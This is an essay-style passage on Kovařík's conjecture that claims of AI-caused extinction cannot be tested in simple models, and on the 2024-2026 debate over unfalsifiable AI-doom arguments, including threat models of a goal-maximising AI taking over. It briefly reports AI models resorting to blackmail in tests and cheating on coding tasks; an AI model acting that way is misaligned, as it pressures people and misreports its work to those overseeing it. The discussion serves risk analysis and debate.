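If researchers have written down which states of a model are lethal, they can specify the goal by adding an instruction to avoid those states. For a research team able to write that description, this takes far less than five years of effort by the whole Earth. When "large" refers to difficulty, the law is therefore false in all models of this type, but this follows from Kovařík's definition and is not a discovery about the models. The same goal is much harder to specify in the real world because it depends on concepts such as "person" and "dead", which are difficult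 to express in terms of physics.

Such a goal also would not make an AI safe in any ordinary sense, because one survivor on Earth, in any condition, would be enough to satisfy it.

This reasoning does not apply if researchers can analyse a model without knowing which of its states are lethal. Marklund and colleagues' theorem on how much information a safe proxy needs is about such a model. In their simplest case, each outcome is independently safe or unsafe at random. The proof uses only the probabilities, so someone can understand all of it without knowing whether any particular outcome is safe. The description of the model therefore does not provide a list of states to penalise.

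The simple case also shows how much the untrained robot and the superintelligent one can differ in safety. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, but 90% of the agent's possible policies lead to safe outcomes. An agent that picks a policy at random is then safe 90% of the time, while one that knows the environment perfectly and optimises an arbitrary goal is safe only 1% of the time.

Chance determines which outcomes are safe in Marklund and colleagues' model, as it does in Kovařík's digit sequence. But they intend the model to help people assess a real risk, so it might be a counterexample to the conjecture. One obstacle is that its catastrophes are outcomes of low value, so φ would have to map them to extinction. Another is that the model assumes outcomes are independent, whereas in reality people who learn that one outcome is lethal usually learn something about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues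 argue that this knowledge need not help much, since similar outcomes are likely to be out of reach at the same time, and a safe goal would still have to cover a great many alternatives.

If a model like theirs counts as somewhat accurate, the conjecture may well be false. If it does not, Kovařík still needs a reason to think that every accurate and analysable model contains a short description of its lethal states.

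## Responses and the argument over unfalsifiable claims, 2024 to 2026

Kovařík draws two conclusions from his conjecture that the law is false in any reasonably accurate model simple enough to analyse. The first is that the lack of a proof that AI could cause extinction is only weak evidence that AI is safe. Some people think that if the danger were real, somebody would have produced a proof or another rigorous argument by now. Kovařík sympathises with this reasoning in general but thinks it fails for AI, because if his conjecture is correct, no analysable model can show that the law is true, even if it is true in the real world.

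Suppose, as a made-up example, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and a 90% chance that researchers would have proved it by now if it were. The lack of a proof should then lower the 20% to about 2.4%. If researchers would have had only a 5% chance of proving a real danger, the 20% should fall only to about 19%. It doesn't rise in either case. Kovařík later made the same point, saying that a good excuse for the missing proof is no reason to believe in the danger, but that some people should undo part of their earlier shift towards disbelief.

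The excuse applies only to the lack of a proof of the law itself. Researchers can still prove related results, such as Marklund and colleagues' theorem about proxies with too little information, and observe how AI systems behave.

Kovařík also concludes that computer science may have a blind spot. Its researchers deliberately keep their models simple, which has served them well, but the danger might not show up in simple models. He suggests that thought experiments or cautious extrapolation from well-chosen real-world experiments might reveal it, but he thinks most computer scientists do not respect these methods.

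He then makes a much stronger claim, that the fields building AI are "fundamentally unqualified" to judge its risks. This does not follow, because even if computer scientists cannot test the law with their usual models, they may know a lot about how capable AI systems will become and whether those systems will pursue goals at all. The danger depends on both. They could also run the experiments that Kovařík recommends. And if the usual methods cannot detect the danger, that is a problem for anyone who is confident that it is real or confident that it is not.

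### What counts as extinction

Two readers raised objections under Kovařík's announcement of the companion paper. Both objections were about the word "extinction", not the conjecture or the definitions in the two posts.

One reader considered literal extinction an odd outcome to study because it depends on things that are hard to reason about. For example, an AI that cares nothing for people might still preserve some of them, or copies of their minds, if it expected to meet aliens who would trade for them. The reader also mentioned acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting each other's actions.

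Kovařík replied that his ideas do not depend on this choice. He was asking what a model needs in order to test arguments for extinction, not whether those arguments succeed. That is a fair defence of the companion paper, but the choice affects whether the law is true under the second post's definition. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and can get more metal by trading living people than by killing them. The states with the most paperclips then contain living people, so this goal is not in G_ext. If most goals were like this, the law would be false, even though people would have lost all control over their future.

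The reader also proposed the wording "catastrophic outcome", with a footnote defining it as a more than 50% chance that AI kills over a billion people, and noted that the standard term is "existential risk". Kovařík objected that a billion people could die in an accident that left humanity in charge, and that "existential risk" includes futures in which humanity survives but does more harm than good, for instance by spreading factory farming across space. He wanted a term for a single misaligned AI taking over, and tentatively suggested "full loss-of-control to AIs".

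The other reader distinguished an "uncaring" AI from one that successfully pursues a bad goal. An uncaring AI would spare people if somebody paid it enough. An AI built to reduce suffering would refuse the payment, because killing everyone serves its goal. One built to maximise suffering would create more people, so its goal would not be in G_ext. The reader argued that developers should not start with a terrible goal, even if they plan to correct it as they go, because they may not correct it in time.

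This reader also applied the companion paper's method to the paper itself. If an AI's treatment of people depends on what others would pay for them, a model of literal extinction has to include those others. A model without them can't test the claim, just as a model with a stationary Moon can't test Bob's objection to the rocket. To avoid this requirement, the reader suggested redefining "Extinction", with a capital letter, as an outcome in which people are powerless and an uncaring AI decides their fate.

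### Barnett's complaint and Kovařík's restatement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of advanced AI, announced a new communications strategy in 2024. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, replied in the comments. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, but he thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless there was a global pause. He complained that MIRI relied on analogies and informal arguments and rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the disaster, which made its theories appear unfalsifiable. He argued that a model good enough to justify such confidence should also yield predictions that others could use to check it.

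Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had argued that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Several commenters defended this. One pointed out that anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. The same commenter added that a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody knows when.

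Barnett accepted that this is sometimes true when people have strong evidence for the endpoint, but he had seen no comparable evidence for AI. Another commenter noted that predicting the endpoint usually involves predicting something about the path. Climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070.

Kovařík replied to Barnett in the same thread with a simplified argument for the danger:

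1. Some important future AI systems will behave as if they were trying to maximise a goal.
2. AI progress can involve sudden jumps. At some point, an AI that is poor at maximising its goal will give way to one that is very good at it and can treat people as just another part of its environment.
3. For virtually any goal specification, maximising it well enough leads to everyone's death.

Kovařík restated the third premise, the law itself, as the claim that any non-trivial goal people come up with causes extinction when maximised, unless they spend an extreme amount of effort specifying it, such as more than five years of work by the whole of civilisation. This settles an ambiguity in the second post, where "large" could refer either to the number of dangerous goals or to the difficulty of specifying a safe one. For example, he said that training an AI on human feedback for a year and then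 optimising the result extremely hard would kill everyone.

He considered the law plausible in the real world, on the strength of thought experiments. But he argued that even if it is true there, it is false wherever people could currently check it by proof or experiment, because simple environments allow ways of finding a safe goal that fail in reality. He listed five:

- The environment contains no people, or its people cannot die.
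- It has no resources or anything else that would be useful for many different goals, so the agent has little reason to disrupt it.
- A simple formula determines whether the people are extinct, so the designer can penalise any state that satisfies it.
- Only a few actions kill people, so the designer can penalise those.
- A simple rule limits the agent's impact, such as a ban on going past certain coordinates in a gridworld.

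These correspond roughly to the conditions in the companion paper. For example, a formula for extinction requires "person" and "dead" to be simple concepts in the model, which NC1 rules out.

Kovařík's reply explains why MIRI might lack rigorous evidence for the law, but it does much less to defend MIRI's confidence. He said no public writing he knew of could justify a probability of 80% or more for either of the first two premises, or for the negation of either. If this argument were the only route to extinction, a probability above 80% for the conclusion would require a probability above 80% for every premise. One commenter noted that Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, claims to have several separate routes.

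The first two premises are also easier to test, because people can observe whether AI systems become more goal-directed and whether their abilities increase in jumps. The difficulty of proving the law therefore does not justify a lack of predictions about either premise.

Another reply in the thread did not depend on the law. Its author argued that if nobody can describe a solution to a hard problem, there probably isn't one available. But a problem can kill people even if nobody has described it rigorously.

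### The unreachable colonies

Kovařík added an example, which he credited to the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, of a world much like ours where the law would be provably false. In that world, people build advanced AI only after colonising space at close to the speed of light, and some colonies are already too far away for anything from Earth to reach. The AI cannot kill the people there, however powerful it is. Kovařík said he would accept this as refuting the law in that world, and would ignore the possibility that the AI finds a way to travel faster than light.

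So the law is falsifiable in principle. Conitzer's result holds under the second post's definition only if Ω excludes states that the AI cannot reach, as in the example of the button behind a wall. Otherwise a goal such as maximizing paperclips could still be in G_ext, because its top-ranked states may be ones in which the AI has dismantled every colony.

### The bunker

Kovařík later asked readers of LessWrong for examples of claims that are known to be true but would have been impossible to test in other circumstances. His best example was of people who have spent their whole lives in an underground bunker, where they see things fall but never see two objects attract each other. Newton's theory that all objects with mass attract each other would seem to them stranger and more complicated than "things fall down", and it would make no prediction they could realistically check.

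A reader pointed out that they could easily check the theory with Henry Cavendish's experiment, which measures the weak attraction between heavy balls inside a room. Their difficulty would be thinking of the theory in the first place. Kovařík conceded that this partly spoiled the analogy, since people thought of AI risk long before they had powerful AI. The reader's point also suggests a more general worry about his position, that a claim can seem untestable only because nobody has yet thought of the right experiment.

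Another reader offered a better example from cosmology. In about 100 billion years, the distant galaxies will have faded from view and the nearby ones will probably have merged into one. Astronomers living then would be unable to test the true claim that there are billions of other galaxies. The example shows that an untestable claim can be true, but it doesn't show how often untestable claims are true. We know this one is true because we can see those galaxies now, whereas nobody has been able to observe what happens when an AI pursues a goal to the extreme.

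Kovařík excluded some phenomena from his search, including global warming and nuclear winter, because people can demonstrate them in simplified models that many accept as informative. The climate is very complicated, yet simple models of it provide real evidence, so he needs a specific reason why extinction from AI is different. The companion paper's conditions are his attempt to give one.

Some replies questioned the rule that a claim is probably false if nobody can falsify it. One reader objected that if X is unfalsifiable, so is not-X, and the rule cannot count against both. Another said that suspicion should fall on high confidence in a claim that is hard to check. Kovařík agreed, and said he should have asked when it is wrong to treat unfalsifiability as *evidence* against a claim. He still considered treating it that way a useful rule of thumb against conspiracy theories and motivated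 reasoning.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar point about symmetry in the thread on MIRI. He argued that people can call a theory unfalsifiable only in comparison with another theory that makes the same predictions. If MIRI's theory and a more optimistic one agree until it is too late, neither is more falsifiable than the other. Another commenter, Martin Randall, disagreed, arguing that no finite wait can refute the claim that Jesus will return, but his return tomorrow would refute the claim that he won't. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is still a little evidence against the claim that he will.

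Randall is right about the usual definition of falsifiability, which requires only that some possible observation would contradict the claim. Kokotajlo's comparison is more useful for deciding what to believe, because evidence can favour one theory over another only if they make different predictions.

### *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025, when he and his Mechanize co-founders criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems alien goals, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

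Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they want the theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems. Otherwise, they consider it "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares do list some worrying behaviour, such as AI models resorting to blackmail in tests or cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human, so it is poor evidence of alien goals. They compare suspecting friendly AI systems of hiding murderous plans to suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made cookies of trying to poison the office.

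This criticism mostly concerns a different question from Kovařík's. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers will not get the goal they train for. Under the law, virtually any goal would be fatal if pursued to the extreme, even if training instilled it perfectly. S.K. comes close to the law in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, by claiming that there is no known goal an AI could maximise without disaster, but does not argue for this in detail. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, argued that an AI's preferences need not be alien to be dangerous, because optimising anything short of the full set of human preferences would be disastrous. Another reader replied that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

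The essay's case for gradual correction is more directly relevant to Kovařík's work. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between an AI too weak to resist control and one that can destroy humanity. They note that Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix problems. They add that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it.

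If they are right, the weak version could be true without AI posing any actual danger, as Kovařík allowed in the first post. The danger depends on whether problems appear early enough and whether people can still correct them, and a quantitative version would have to account for both. The record so far comes from systems that could not have killed everyone. In the earlier toy curve with an error of 0.01, outcomes improved with every doubling of power until the one that caused extinction, so a good record at low power is compatible with both views.

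Several replies gave reasons why evidence from current systems might be uninformative. One reader on the Forum argued that dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until AI systems are very capable. S.K. noted that no known model could survive on its own or take over, so none would gain anything by trying. Like Kovařík's argument, these replies explain why evidence might be missing without supplying any. Barnett and colleagues do not mention Kovařík, and neither do the objections described here.

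### AI-found proofs and the missing model

When Kovařík asked about untestable claims, he also asked for cases that formal analysis obviously could not reach in practice. He called the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, a debatable case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, has since proved it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

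Randall had used the same problem in his exchange with Kokotajlo. He took from a 2007 MIRI blog post the prediction that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis. One success was enough to confirm this prediction, though no particular AI's failure could have refuted it. Confirming the law in a similar way would involve human extinction, so nobody would be left to record the result.

Stronger provers could affect Kovařík's conjecture because it depends on which models people can analyse. In his comment on the MIRI thread, he referred to proofs that take a "realistic" amount of effort, and AI has changed what is realistic. Some models are easy to write down but have been too hard to analyse, and a prover might show that the law holds in one of them. If the model were also reasonably accurate, the proof would refute the stronger form of the conjecture. Still, no prover can provide a general method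 for predicting every pattern in the Game of Life.

The main obstacle to proving the law for the real world is that it has no precise statement. In a footnote to his announcement of the paper, Kovařík called his unpublished mathematics on the subject "pseudo-math" because it relies on vague concepts, such as optimisation power and the complexity of a specification, that he did not know how to formalise. Another difficulty is that nobody can write down the interpretation φ in full.

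AI might also help with this work by proposing definitions and building richer models. But Lean checks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Researchers would still have to compare a model with the world to find out whether it represents people, resources and an AI's options accurately enough.
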